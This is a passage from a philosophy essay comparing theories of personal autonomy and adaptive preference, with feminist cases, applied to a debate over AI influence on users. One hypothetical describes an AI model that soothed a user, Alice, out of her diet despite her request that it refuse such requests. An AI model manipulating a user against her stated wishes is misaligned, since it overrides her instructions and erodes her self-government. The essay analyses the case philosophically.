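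An unwilling addict has such a volition but fails to satisfy it. He wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but acts on his craving instead. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and others took up his idea as an account of autonomy. On this view, a desire is a person's own, wherever it came from, if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, wanting it to move her and feeling no serious ambivalence about that.

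The wife passes this test because she acts on her husband's wishes and wants to be someone who does. Andrea Westlund, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds her remarkable partly because "she seems so unambivalent about her subservient role".

One problem for this account is explaining why the higher-order desire has authority. The wife's wish to be deferential is just another desire, and the upbringing that produced her deference probably produced her approval of it too. If that approval needs a third-order desire to authorise it, an infinite regress begins. If it needs nothing further, Frankfurt has to explain what makes it special. He later suggested that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with her desires and has no interest in changing them. That ends the regress, but a thoroughly indoctrinated person may be as satisfied with her desires as anyone else.

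What a person concludes on reflection can even be less authentic than what they feel. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005), gives the example of Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When Jude reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to misdescribe his passion as friendly concern for a relative. His jealousy and cold sweats are better evidence of what he wants than this description.

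The other problem with Frankfurt's test is that it covers only how someone's desires are arranged now. A hypnotist could implant a desire, the desire to have it, and a feeling of contentment with both. The victim would pass the test, although she seems clearly not to be governing herself. Philosophers call this the problem of manipulation. Frankfurt accepted the consequence. He held that a manipulator might give someone a new character, and that she would then be responsible for what she did from it, because we all owe our characters to causes we didn't control. The sceptic about the ban on AI influence reasons in much the same way.

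### Reflecting, and being good at it

Marilyn Friedman argues in *Autonomy, Gender, Politics* (2003) that a person acts autonomously when she acts on wants that she has reflected on and endorsed. Autonomy on this account depends on a process of reflection rather than on how her desires are arranged. For Friedman, reflection need not be long or even conscious, and it can take the form of emotion or imagination. A nurse who notices how much she misses the ward during her holidays may be reflecting on her career, even though she never deliberately assesses it.

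Friedman applies her account to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Coercion makes her choices a less reliable guide to what she cares about. But Friedman thinks her choices can still express what she cares about, and that her decision to stay is autonomous if she really cares about the marital norms she is following. She may even foresee that staying will later reduce her autonomy somewhat, since autonomy is one value among several and she may rank her marriage vows above it.

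So the wife counts as autonomous if she has reflected on her deference and it expresses her deepest commitments. Friedman treats this as a threshold, above which people can be more or less autonomous, and she places women who accept subservience lower than women who reject what she calls "autonomy-devaluing norms". Friedman may not be entitled to this ranking. If only the process matters, and the wife thought about her marriage as long and as honestly as a neighbour who left hers, the two women should be equally autonomous. Friedman could reply that subservient women usually reflect less well. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to this wife, so Friedman would have to admit that what a woman chooses affects how autonomous she is.

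Friedman also defends a low threshold on practical grounds, because a demanding theory encourages people to see more of their neighbours as failures and to respect them less. An essay in The Philosopher similarly warns that if we think oppression takes away autonomy, we are likely to conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them. These dangers are a good reason for caution before overruling the wife, but they don't show that she governs her own life, since we can have reasons to treat people as self-governing even when we doubt that they are.

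Diana Tietjens Meyers asks how well a person can work out what she wants and live by it. In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), Meyers argues that the authentic self has to be made, and that it develops as a person uses the skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. With these skills, a person finds out what she feels and wants, decides what sort of person to be, and acts on that decision. Meyers calls the ability to use them together "autonomy competency". She rejects the search for a self free of social influence because she doubts that anyone could reach one, and because people who did would be at the mercy of whatever they found there. Somebody born with unfortunate dispositions could then never be autonomous.

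In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Meyers breaks the competency down further. A person needs introspection, memory and imagination to know her feelings and picture other lives she could lead, and reasoning to compare those lives. Communication skills let her benefit from other people's advice. Self-nurturing skills help her recover from setbacks without concluding that she is worthless, and volitional skills help her resist pressure to conform. Children can learn these skills from their parents without a theory of them, much as they learn to walk without studying physiology.

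Upbringing can also develop the skills unevenly. Meyers thinks that Western girls learn an emotional receptiveness that helps them discover what they feel but makes it harder for them to define and direct themselves, and that the opposite is likely true of boys. She also distinguishes local autonomy, the ability to decide well in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide large questions, such as whether to have children or devote oneself to a career. A woman whose family never let her consider any future except marriage may run her household very well and stand up to tradesmen. She has plenty of local autonomy but little programmatic autonomy, because she never really decided whether to marry.

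Meyers offers the most useful diagnosis of the wife so far. Hill says that the wife tends not to form interests, values and ideals, which suggests that she hardly ever uses her skills of self-definition. Meyers can therefore question her autonomy without condemning deference itself. But this criticism depends on that detail. Another wife might have imagined living alone, discussed it with friends, compared the two lives carefully and chosen to serve her husband anyway. Meyers would have to call that wife autonomous, and seems willing to, since she doubts that complying with subordinating norms is enough to show a lack of autonomy.

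Critics have asked whether a theory that requires self-nurturing and self-esteem is neutral about values. Meyers answers by comparing her theory to the experimental method in science, which depends on values such as accurate data and repeatable results but doesn't determine what anybody will discover. Similarly, the skills she describes depend on resilience, imagination and self-esteem but don't determine what anybody will choose. The comparison is fair, though it shows that her theory requires more of a person than reflection.

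### Christman's two tests

John Christman made the history of a desire part of the test. He requires that the person be competent, which includes being reasonably rational, informed and self-controlled. He also requires that the desire be authentic, and he has defined this in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out:

1. Non-resistance (1991): a desire is authentic if and only if the person did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it.
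2. Non-alienation (2009): a desire is authentic if and only if, were she to reflect critically on the process that led to it, she would not be alienated from the desire. To be alienated is to judge it negatively or react to it with negative feelings.

Suppose a mother forces her daughter to practise the piano every day, and the daughter fights her over it for years. At thirty, the daughter loves to play. She resisted the process that produced this love, so the love seems to fail the test of non-resistance. It passes the test of non-alienation, because she is glad to have it even when she remembers being forced to practise. Christman's own example is someone who thinks his upbringing was too restrictive but accepts the way he turned out. He contrasts this with a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because she was kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would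 disown the cause on learning this, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

The required attitude is quite undemanding. Someone can regard a trait with irony or mild regret without being alienated from it, as long as she doesn't feel constricted by it or want to be rid of it. Christman adds that the imagined reflection must not be distorted, for example by drugs, intimidation or an education that left the person barely able to ask questions.

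The wife can pass both tests. She may have learned deference the way most people learn their basic values, from parents and teachers she admired. If someone showed her the whole history, she might say that her mother had raised her well.

The reflection Christman requires is also hypothetical, and a review of his 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to this. On his account, a person who never asks herself how to live could be fully autonomous because of what she would have concluded if she had asked. Other people could then decide for her what that conclusion would be, which is awkward for a theory meant to protect people's right to speak for themselves. But actual reflection has drawbacks too. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her long relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever,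 the announcement will probably upset her partner.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two characters who help show whether history matters in itself. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is an equally gifted colleague who has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and then, without Beth's knowledge, erase Beth's competing values overnight and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new enthusiasm, she endorses it completely.

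The two women now have the same values, higher-order desires and skills. If Ann governs her life and Beth doesn't, the reason must lie in their pasts. Mele thought their pasts do explain the difference. He held, roughly, that a person is not autonomous with respect to a value if its source bypassed her capacities for controlling her mind, she did not arrange this herself, and she cannot in practice shed the value. Ann's values also have social causes, since she presumably had teachers who inspired her. But her teachers had to influence her through her judgment, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's.

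Mele's case does not show that a desire needs a particular kind of history to be autonomous. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and assembles a woman, Cara, from the mud with exactly Ann's values. Nobody taught her anything, and she never had other values. Her love of philosophy is plausibly her own from the first minute. If so, Beth's problem is that somebody destroyed her values and replaced them without her participation, not that she lacks a necessary history that Ann has. Mele's condition likewise rules out some histories without requiring any. Such a condition also fits Noggle's view that early upbringing doesn't override anyone's values.

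Frankfurt's position is more attractive when applied to Beth ten years later. By then she has written three books and made friends through her work, and it would be strange to tell her that none of this is really her life. Perhaps she has made the implanted values her own by living with them and testing them against new experiences. But the dean still wronged Beth as she was before, and a defender of the ban can object to what he did that night whatever we say about her autonomy a decade later.

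Christman's test of non-alienation gives a less definite result for Beth than Mele's does. If she learned that the dean had her brainwashed, she might be horrified. But she now values philosophical work above almost everything, so she might instead say that he did her a favour. Christman could discount this answer by arguing that the brainwashing distorted her reflection. The result then depends on what counts as distortion, which is much harder to say for ordinary upbringing.

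### The student who judges by the standards she was taught

Paul Benson raised this difficulty for Christman's first test in *Autonomy and Oppressive Socialization* (1991). He described an eighteen-year-old student who excels in her studies, has many friends and is active, yet regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money straightening or curling her hair, improving her make-up and changing the shape of her body. She has absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance.

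Benson argued that she would not have resisted the development of this idea even if she had watched it happen. If she had seen at twelve how magazines were teaching her to examine her face for faults, she would probably have thought they were giving her useful advice. The same influence produced both her desire and the standards she would use to judge how she acquired it.

The test of non-alienation doesn't obviously help. The student's negative feelings are about her hair and figure, not about her wish to improve them. She might consider that wish sensible.

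Christman could say that the student's upbringing distorted her reflection, as the brainwashing distorted Beth's. But her upbringing didn't bypass her reasoning. She is intelligent, she can read critics of the beauty industry, and she formed her standards in the way people usually do. If social influence counts as distortion whenever it shapes the standards people reflect with, then everyone's reflection is distorted and nobody is autonomous, which is roughly the sceptic's view. If it counts as distortion only when the resulting standards are bad, the theory is no longer neutral about content. A procedural theorist needs a way to identify distortion that avoids both results.

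Garnett doubts that any theory of this kind can show that the wife lacks autonomy. He argues that human psychology is flexible enough for almost any attitude to become central to someone's character, so deference can belong to a person's deepest self. He calls this the "problem of the plastic self". Some theorists respond by judging the content of the wife's values, and say she lacks autonomy because those values are mistaken. Garnett thinks they need to explain why having mistaken values is a failure of self-government rather than some other kind of failure.

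### What the best procedural reply gives up

Christman returns to the problem in his chapter of Veltman and Piper's book, where he compares four women whose lives change drastically. Abby, a runner, is paralysed from the waist down in a car accident at twenty-five. She despairs for a while, then takes up writing again and becomes an accomplished author of stories and poems. Bernice has a similar accident but never adjusts, and at forty she is isolated and drinking. Kaew leaves Thailand for what she thinks is a factory job in Japan, but has to work as a prostitute for four years to pay off a debt. She stays after the debt is gone, and eventually manages the bar and helps to traffic other young women. Irina is in the same kind of captivity, but hides money and never stops planning her escape.

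Abby seems to have regained her autonomy by adapting to her new life, while Kaew seems to have lost hers by adapting. Irina seems to keep some of hers by refusing to adapt. Injustice can't fully explain these differences, because Kaew and Irina suffer the same injustice. Christman explains them by what he calls reflexive self-affirmation. People act as someone in particular, such as a mother, a poet or a survivor, and each act normally reinforces their sense that being that person is worthwhile, which gives them a reason to carry on. This can happen without their stopping to reflect. Alienation occurs when this feedback breaks down into shame or inner conflict. Abby sees herself as a writer, and Irina sees herself as a survivor even while she does work she hates. Bernice, however, gets into her wheelchair every day without finding anything in her life to affirm.

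Christman concedes that his earlier notion of self-acceptance on reflection was "undertheorized", and he now requires a sense of self-worth, which makes his theory weakly substantive. He defends the requirement on psychological grounds, arguing that people who lack this attitude can't do the deciding and self-accepting that autonomy consists of, so he needn't claim that the attitude is morally correct. He also accepts that society has to supply the roles in which people recognise themselves. Emily Dickinson needed the idea of a successful poet, even though she didn't need anybody to tell her that she was a wonderful one. His account can't settle whether Kaew is autonomous until we know how she understands herself. If she sees herself as a resilient survivor who is providing for her family, and the other conditions hold, he would call her autonomous.

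The revision probably gives the right verdict on Benson's student, since looking in the mirror each morning makes her a little more ashamed, so the feedback isn't working. But it gives the wrong verdict on a classmate who absorbed the same norms, happens to meet them, and is delighted by what she sees in the mirror. If the norms make the student's desire less her own, it is odd that the classmate should count as autonomous because of her looks.

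The wife in Hill's example is also proud of who she is, so at first she seems to meet the requirement of self-worth too. Christman could answer that pride in serving someone is different from regarding one's own judgment as worth having, and that a woman who ranks all her opinions below her husband's lacks the second attitude. This seems right about the wife. But then the requirement of self-worth excludes her, and reflection contributes very little to that result.

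Garnett suggests another explanation for why people disagree about the deferential wife. Her choice of a deferential life may be fully autonomous, even though that life contains less autonomy than other lives would. Day by day, her husband's wishes determine what she does, whatever they are. Because this explanation relies on a relation between two people, it goes beyond procedural accounts and towards those that make social conditions part of autonomy itself.

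### Being glad of it afterwards

The pianist, Beth and the wife all welcome what other people made of them. Alice, the user whose assistant soothed her out of her diet, is also truly satisfied with the result. On Frankfurt's account, her new preference is her own. It also passes Friedman's threshold if Alice has reflected on it and it expresses what she now cares about most. Meyers would ask whether Alice can still notice her worries and imagine a healthier life, or whether months of soothing have weakened those skills. Christman's earlier test probably excludes the preference, since Alice had asked the assistant to refuse such requests and would have resisted if she had seen what it was doing. His later test admits it if she can hear the whole story without wanting her old concern back.

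The tests give different results because non-resistance depends on Alice's attitude while she was being changed, and non-alienation on her attitude afterwards. It isn't obvious that either attitude should always decide the matter. If the earlier one did, the pianist could never come to own the love of music that she fought against as a child. But if the later one did, an influence could be justified simply because it was thorough enough to make the person approve of it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, proposes procedural conditions that cover a person's past, present and future together. These at least address whether the person will still be able to change her mind, which her approval at a single moment can't show.

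Welcoming an influence afterwards counts for something, but how much depends on how the approval came about. Christman excludes reflection under factors that guarantee a particular result, and the idea extends to less extreme cases. Plenty of children whose parents force them to practise the piano grow up hating it, so we learn something about a grown woman from the fact that she is glad of it. The dean's brainwashers would have made almost anyone in Beth's position grateful, so we learn little from her gratitude except that the brainwashing worked. Alice's assistant would have done something other than soothe her if it had found that this satisfied her more, and she would probably have been just as pleased.

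## When do social conditions take autonomy away?

Marina Oshana imagined two submissive housewives who came to endorse their lives through the same psychological process, so any test of reflection would give the same result for both. One lives in a society where she could leave her husband if she changed her mind, while the other has no way out, though she has never looked for one. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, uses this example to explain a disagreement between two kinds of relational theory.

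On a causally relational account, the women are equally autonomous. Social conditions help or hinder autonomy, but autonomy consists of psychological states and abilities, and these women have the same ones. On a constitutively relational account, social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so the woman who can't leave has less of it, even if being unable to leave has never affected her thinking. Fitness and popularity differ in a similar way. A good park may help a man get fit, but his fitness is a fact about his body, whereas his popularity partly consists in other people liking him.

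Causal and constitutive theories need different evidence. A causal theorist who thinks that oppression has reduced a woman's autonomy has to find the damage it did to her mind. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) explains that Christman's theory is causal. Christman worries about a girl whose elders punish her whenever she shows curiosity about other ways to live, because this may leave her unable to reflect. On his theory, she keeps her autonomy if she grows up able to think for herself anyway. A constitutive theorist doesn't have to find any damage, because having no way out is itself a loss of autonomy.

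### Sour grapes and a violent marriage

A lack of options often affects what people want. Preferences adjusted to restricted or oppressive options are called adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) took its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Elster thought that wanting something unattainable is uncomfortable, and that the mind can relieve the discomfort by dropping the desire without the person noticing. He called this "a blind psychic process". If the fox had tasted the grapes and found them sour, he would also have changed his mind, but because he had learned something about them.

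Martha Nussbaum used the term for a slower process, lifelong habituation. She described poor working women in India who stayed with husbands who beat them. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she writes that one of them, Vasanti, thought the beatings were bad but accepted them as something every wife has to expect. Vasanti may never have seriously hoped for anything else.

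The fox wanted the grapes on Monday and not on Tuesday, so an observer could see that his preference had changed. Habituation, by contrast, may leave no earlier preference to compare with the present one. The fox also changed his opinion of the grapes, whereas Vasanti still thought that being beaten was bad. Her view of what she could expect from a marriage had adapted instead.

People adjust their wishes to what is possible all the time, often wisely. A man of fifty who no longer longs to play professional football hasn't lost control of his life. Yet some philosophers treat adaptive preferences, meaning wishes adjusted in this way, as the standard example of desires that aren't autonomous. Friedman points out that everyone faces limits and therefore has adaptive preferences. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, agrees that society always shapes what people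 want, but thinks a theory of autonomy must distinguish oppressive shaping from other kinds.

### Being able to judge, and feeling entitled to

Susan Wolf (1987) proposed that an autonomous person must be able to recognise moral reasons. Her example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and adopts his values completely. JoJo does what he wants and approves of his own desires. But Wolf thinks his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong, and that he is therefore neither free nor responsible for what he does. She requires only the ability to recognise moral reasons, so someone who knows that cruelty is wrong and is cruel anyway can still be autonomous.

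Someone can accept her own oppression and still meet Wolf's condition. Vasanti could see that the beatings were bad, which suggests that she kept at least some of the ability Wolf requires. A woman whose upbringing had left her unable to see that her own pain mattered would lack that ability. The main difficulty is that Wolf may be describing moral responsibility rather than autonomy. JoJo's childhood may make it unfair to blame him fully for his cruelty, but the cruelty could still be thoroughly his own.

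Paul Benson at first defended a version of this idea that didn't rely on objective morality. He held that autonomy requires normative competence, the ability to recognise the standards that apply in some area of life and to judge one's options by them. These were the standards of the people and institutions in one's life. His own example of the student who worries about her looks is a problem for this version, because she knows the beauty standards of her circle well. Benson would need a standard from outside that circle to call her incompetent, and his theory didn't supply one.

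In 1994 Benson proposed a different condition, a sense of one's own worth. He imagined an excitable, passionate woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him, and the medical establishment of the time agrees with him, so she comes to believe she is going mad. She can still reason, and she accepted the diagnosis for what looked like good reasons. But she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does, and Benson thinks this takes away her autonomy.

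This account seems right about the physician's wife, and it explains how other people can reduce someone's autonomy without impairing her reasoning. It is less helpful with people who are content. Natalie Stoljar objected in 2000 that Benson's student may feel competent to explain her behaviour by the standards of the fashion industry, since she believes those standards apply to her. Women who have fully accepted an oppressive norm are often confident advocates of it.

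### Answering for oneself

Andrea Westlund's *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) makes autonomy depend on whether a person holds herself answerable to possible critics for the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund imagines two religious fundamentalists who both accept that women should be subordinate. One takes other people's objections seriously and responds to them, although they don't convince her, while the other doesn't respond at all. In Westlund's view, only the first is autonomous, despite their identical beliefs.

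The second woman may be what Westlund calls deeply deferential. When asked why she defers to her husband, such a woman can only repeat his reasons, so it is natural to say that he is speaking, not her. A woman who defers to her husband but can answer for it in her own voice passes Westlund's test. Westlund therefore distinguishes between contented women whom other theorists judge as one group, without saying what any of them should want.

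In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, Benson (2011) doubted that Westlund's account is as neutral as it seems, because a woman who holds herself answerable is already applying a norm to herself. Westlund conceded in her reply that the line between neutral and mildly value-laden theories may not be sharp. Christman asked why the critic had to be a person, when a cleverly programmed machine could ask the same questions. Westlund answered that an autonomous person, besides having good answers, feels that she owes a response to people who have a legitimate claim to one.

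James Rocha, who commented alongside Benson, raised the case of Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby doesn't know that he is black. He has written many books defending his views, so Rocha thought Westlund would have to call him autonomous even after he learns that he is black. Westlund replied that Bigsby fails her test because he can't imagine being wrong. Being answerable requires some humility, an openness to finding that one can't defend a commitment. This is a good reply, but it makes her condition more demanding than it first appears, because plenty of people can't seriously imagine being wrong about their ordinary convictions.

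Stoljar objected that people acquire this disposition through education and open debate, which many oppressed women never get. Westlund accepted that some women may be answerable without ever being challenged. She still saw an important difference between such a woman, who would reconsider her values if someone gave her a reason, and one who wouldn't.

Another problem is that the critics may be wrong. Martin recalls the time when psychoanalysts treated homosexuality as a disorder. A gay patient who was open to his analyst's criticism might have tried to become heterosexual, and his openness would have made him understand himself less well. So being answerable protects people best when they have access to more than one set of critics.

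Westlund responds directly to the worry that society has warped a person's values. She says that someone who holds herself answerable for her commitments has "domesticated" the outside processes that helped to form them. Those processes may still have harmed her in other ways, but the person can now review the commitments they produced, and for Westlund this is enough to make her self-governing.

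### Desires that rest on false norms

Stoljar thinks that reflecting on an oppressive norm isn't enough to make it a woman's own. In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), she defends the intuition that preferences shaped by oppressive norms can't be autonomous. She means false norms that a woman has internalised, for example that her worth lies mainly in her beauty, or that having children matters more for her than an education. Such a woman may reason carefully and still not be autonomous, because she can't see that the norm is false. On this view, Benson's student isn't autonomous when she tries to improve her looks, however content she is to do so.

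In this account, social influence takes autonomy away when it involves falsehood and oppression. One girl learns from her mother that girls are bad at mathematics, and another learns from hers that they are good at it. Both beliefs come from social influence, but Stoljar objects only to a desire that rests on the first.

Ordinary cases of deception give Stoljar's account some support. If a doctor lies to a patient about her illness and she agrees to an operation, we wouldn't say she controlled that decision, even though she reasoned well from what he told her. But false beliefs don't always take away control. A couple who buy a house because they wrongly think the local school is good have made a mistake, but the decision is still theirs. Stoljar therefore needs to explain why internalising an oppressive norm is more like being deceived than like making an honest mistake. The best explanation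 is probably that such norms serve somebody else's interests and discourage the people they harm from questioning them. This explanation relies on more than the norm's content and brings her account closer to those of philosophers who look at power.

Benson's more general objection is that theories of this type confuse self-rule with "right-rule". Suppose two sisters think equally hard about whether to give up their careers for their husbands, and one of them reaches the wrong conclusion. If that alone makes her less autonomous, then autonomy means governing one's life well rather than governing it oneself. This is a serious problem, because one reason to value autonomy is that it entitles people to make their own mistakes. Rocha replies that feminists may treat the wrongness of sexism as an objective fact. They may, but the sister's critics still have to show that being wrong about it means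 she isn't governing herself.

Stoljar's later work relies less on the content of desires. By 2014 she was arguing that to be autonomous, women must be free to defy oppressive norms without loss. This condition concerns a woman's circumstances, so she can meet it even if she keeps following the norms.

### Power, whatever one wants

Oshana had already gone further in this direction in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), where she argues that autonomous people must have actual power and authority over the matters that determine how their lives go. Some psychological abilities are also necessary, but they aren't enough. Her main example is a woman living under the Taliban. The law forbids her to support herself, gives custody of her children to her husband and his male relatives, and lets her travel only with a man's permission and in a male relative's company. She has chosen this life out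 of religious conviction and may be happy in it.

Oshana says that the woman isn't autonomous, and that her happiness makes no difference. The Deferential Wife also lacks autonomy, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". A desire for subservience doesn't take autonomy away. Oshana also considers a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison, and holds that he is autonomous as long as he is free and mentally competent. Because her theory doesn't restrict what an autonomous person can want, it is less vulnerable than Stoljar's to the charge of right-rule.

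Baumann uses two invented characters to show how far Oshana's view is from Christman's. Hanna and Peter are both fiercely competitive. Hanna is comfortable with this, but Peter wishes he weren't, so Christman would say that the trait is Hanna's own and not Peter's. But suppose Hanna lives in a place where everyone has to keep competing, and she can't leave. Oshana would then deny that Hanna is autonomous, but she might consider Peter autonomous, even though he hates being competitive, if he could stop competing whenever he liked.

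Critics object that external conditions can't be so decisive. Meyers points out that some people are natural rebels who flourish by defying a repressive society. A dissident under house arrest may know her own mind better than her guards know theirs, and it seems odd to say that they govern themselves and she doesn't. Oshana can answer that the dissident has an autonomous character but not an autonomous life. Baumann suspects that many of these disputes arise because people use the concept for different purposes. Christman wants to know whose choices a democracy must respect, and for this purpose it would be dangerous to exclude the dissident or the devout woman. Oshana wants a standard for judging whether a society is just, and it would be useless if it counted the Taliban's laws as just whenever a woman approved of them.

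Michael Garnett's *The Autonomous Life* (2014) gives a simpler account of what these external conditions have in common. He proposes that a person is autonomous to the extent that it would be hard for others to subject her to their wills. Legal rights, a sense of her own worth and the ability to think critically all matter because they make her harder to rule. On this account, Vasanti's autonomy was limited because she depended on a man who could impose his will on her, whether or not she had come to accept it.

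Garnett's view also separates being ruled from having few options. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a woman alone on a desert island who has to spend all her time escaping from a wild animal, and he thought she couldn't be autonomous. If autonomy is only a matter of not being ruled by others, she is as autonomous as anyone, though her life is dreadful. Unlike Vasanti's husband, the animal isn't trying to decide how a woman should live. Garnett's view captures this distinction, which many theories blur, though some people will think the example refutes the view.

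### Women who know what they are doing

All these accounts describe women from the outside, and Uma Narayan thinks outsiders often misunderstand them. She writes about the Pirzadi, a Sufi community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. The women told her that seclusion severely limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also listed benefits, such as a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Their families' income comes partly from a shrine, and Khader notes that the shrine's appeal depends on the women's visible purity.

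Narayan concludes that these women are bargaining with patriarchy. They have real stakes in the existing arrangement, and they know how it disadvantages them. In her view, they are neither "dupes of patriarchy", who believe whatever men have taught them, nor "prisoners of patriarchy", whom men simply force to comply. Narayan therefore proposes a minimal account, on which a normal adult's choice is autonomous unless she has a serious mental impairment or someone has coerced her outright.

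Narayan's example is most damaging to theories that rely on inferring a woman's beliefs from her behaviour. Stoljar could accept that the Pirzadi women are autonomous if they follow the norms without believing them. But an observer can't easily tell whether a woman believes a norm or has calculated that following it benefits her, and the same woman may do both. The example is less effective against Oshana, who never said that women under severe constraint were foolish. A shrewd bargain can still leave the other side with nearly all the power. Narayan's minimal account suits her main purpose, which is to stop governments from overruling women's choices, but it is much less useful for explaining what is wrong with the terms the women were offered.

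### When the theory harms the people it describes

Khader develops the worry about interference into a general argument against constitutive theories such as Oshana's and Stoljar's later one. She doesn't direct it at Westlund, whose condition concerns a person's disposition rather than her circumstances. Khader says feminists need the concept of autonomy to describe a kind of character that helps women resist oppression and to limit paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good. She thinks constitutive theories work badly for both purposes.

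Her argument about character concerns Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour whose colleagues take her more seriously when she straightens her hair, dresses expensively and never seems angry. If autonomy as an ideal of character means using whatever opportunities her society offers, Lydia should do all this, and so help subordinate herself by reinforcing the expectations that hold women like her back. If it means living as one would in a just society, she should ignore those expectations and sacrifice herself by letting her career suffer.

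Oshana has a fairly good answer to this. Her theory measures how much power people have, without prescribing how they should behave. Khader anticipates this answer and says that such a theory can't serve as an ideal of character. That is a limitation, but many concepts have it, including justice and opportunity.

The argument about paternalism is harder to answer. We usually let people run their own lives because we think they can govern themselves. If oppressed people are less autonomous by definition, they seem to have a weaker claim to make their own decisions than the people who oppress them. The usual objection to coercing them, that it would violate their autonomy, also weakens. Coercion could even count as increasing their autonomy if it gave them options they lacked.

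Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives the example of a teenage girl who agrees to an early marriage. She may dream of a career, but there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. An official who thinks of autonomy as having good opportunities might stop the wedding and believe he had made her more autonomous. He would also have little reason to ask why she was leaving school, though the cause might be violence in the classroom.

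This danger is real. The editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy, whom Khader quotes, report that some people do infer from relational theories that women's "illiberal" choices don't deserve respect. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to protect a person's autonomy. But the argument shows only that a concept can have bad effects when officials use it in a certain way. It doesn't show that the housewife who can't leave governs her life as fully as the one who could. Khader acknowledges this. She thinks that intuitions about such cases conflict too much to decide the matter, and that feminists should choose between rival concepts partly by their consequences.

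### Can the accounts live together?

We can block the inference to paternalism by giving up the idea that only autonomous people deserve respect. Rocha suggests that we owe respect to anyone who is capable of autonomy. Nobody could make Clayton Bigsby autonomous by brainwashing him out of his racism, so even those who want to change him have to reason with him. This works well when someone lacks something internal, but less well for Oshana's theory, because a government could give a woman custody rights or a passport against her wishes.

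Catriona Mackenzie offers a more thorough solution, which she set out in Veltman and Piper's collection. She thinks that autonomy has three dimensions:

- Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important decisions about one's life.
- Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to make those decisions and live by them.
- Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to make them.

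The rival theories can then describe different dimensions of autonomy. The Pirzadi women appear to have plenty of self-governance, since they understand their situation well, but little self-determination. The physician's wife in Benson's example can still reason, but she has lost self-authorisation. Mackenzie argues that distinguishing the dimensions lets us identify what a person lacks and change it. If the Pirzadi women lack education, the remedy would be a school they are willing to attend, and this analysis gives no reason to ban the veil.

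Khader replies that someone still has to weigh the dimensions against each other. If a policy gives a woman opportunities she doesn't want, it increases her self-determination but overrides her self-governance. Mackenzie could say that self-governance always takes priority, but then it looks like the true core of autonomy, and Khader asks why we should call opportunities part of autonomy when we already have the word "opportunity". She also gives the example of a girl whose sexist school has kept her out of an advanced mathematics class, but who ends up in it because she got the room number wrong. Khader thinks a mixed theory has to call this an exercise of the girl's autonomy. That seems unfair to Mackenzie, who could say that the girl has gained an opportunity without yet exercising anything. But Khader's question about weighing is a good one, and Mackenzie's scheme is most convincing when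 the three dimensions aren't combined into a single score.

Martin's reply to the dilemma of seeing women as either dupes or free choosers begins with women who value autonomy but pursue it in ways that undermine it. One of her examples is a student at Duke University who acted in abusive pornography and told an interviewer that it made her feel like a "strong, independent woman". Another comes from Susan Bordo, who argued that young women with anorexia may starve themselves partly to protest a culture that associates the female body with neediness, and self-control with men. They want to show that they have the self-control their culture denies them, but the attempt makes them weak and ill.

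Martin thinks that procedural theories don't explain what has gone wrong here, because they focus on threats such as coercion or a lack of schooling. She thinks theories about internalised norms don't account for the fact that these women have grasped the value of autonomy and are partly rebelling against the norms. She proposes instead that people discover what they value by expressing it, as a writer often finds out what she thinks by writing. They have to use their society's practices and meanings to do this, and an oppressive society gives women poor ones for expressing independence. On this view, a critic can condemn the culture without treating the women as fools.

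Martin says she has given only a foundation for a theory of autonomy, which doesn't yet specify how distorted a person's means of expression must be before they stop governing themselves. She replies to Khader that a finding of reduced autonomy needn't justify disrespect or coercion. People can also use it to identify which practices and institutions ought to change. Whether they do depends more on them than on the theory.

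### The girl and the boy

Khader also makes a point that her opponents can accept. She compares a girl who has learned that it is wrong for women to earn an income with a boy who has learned that he should work because he is a boy. Both got their beliefs from society, so that can't be what is wrong with the girl's belief. If socialisation as such undermined autonomy, then, as Khader writes, "it is unclear why we should value autonomy at all", since nobody could have any.

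None of the philosophers discussed here thinks that knowing a desire came from other people is enough to settle whether it is autonomous. When they conclude that the girl isn't autonomous, they point to something besides the origin of her belief, such as her inability to question it, its falsehood, or her father's power over her, though they disagree about which of these matters. In the argument about a ban, then, critics can't condemn an AI system's influence merely because it came from outside the person. The sceptics' reply that everything else she wants came from outside too isn't enough to excuse it either.

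## If no self is unshaped, what would protecting the present self protect?

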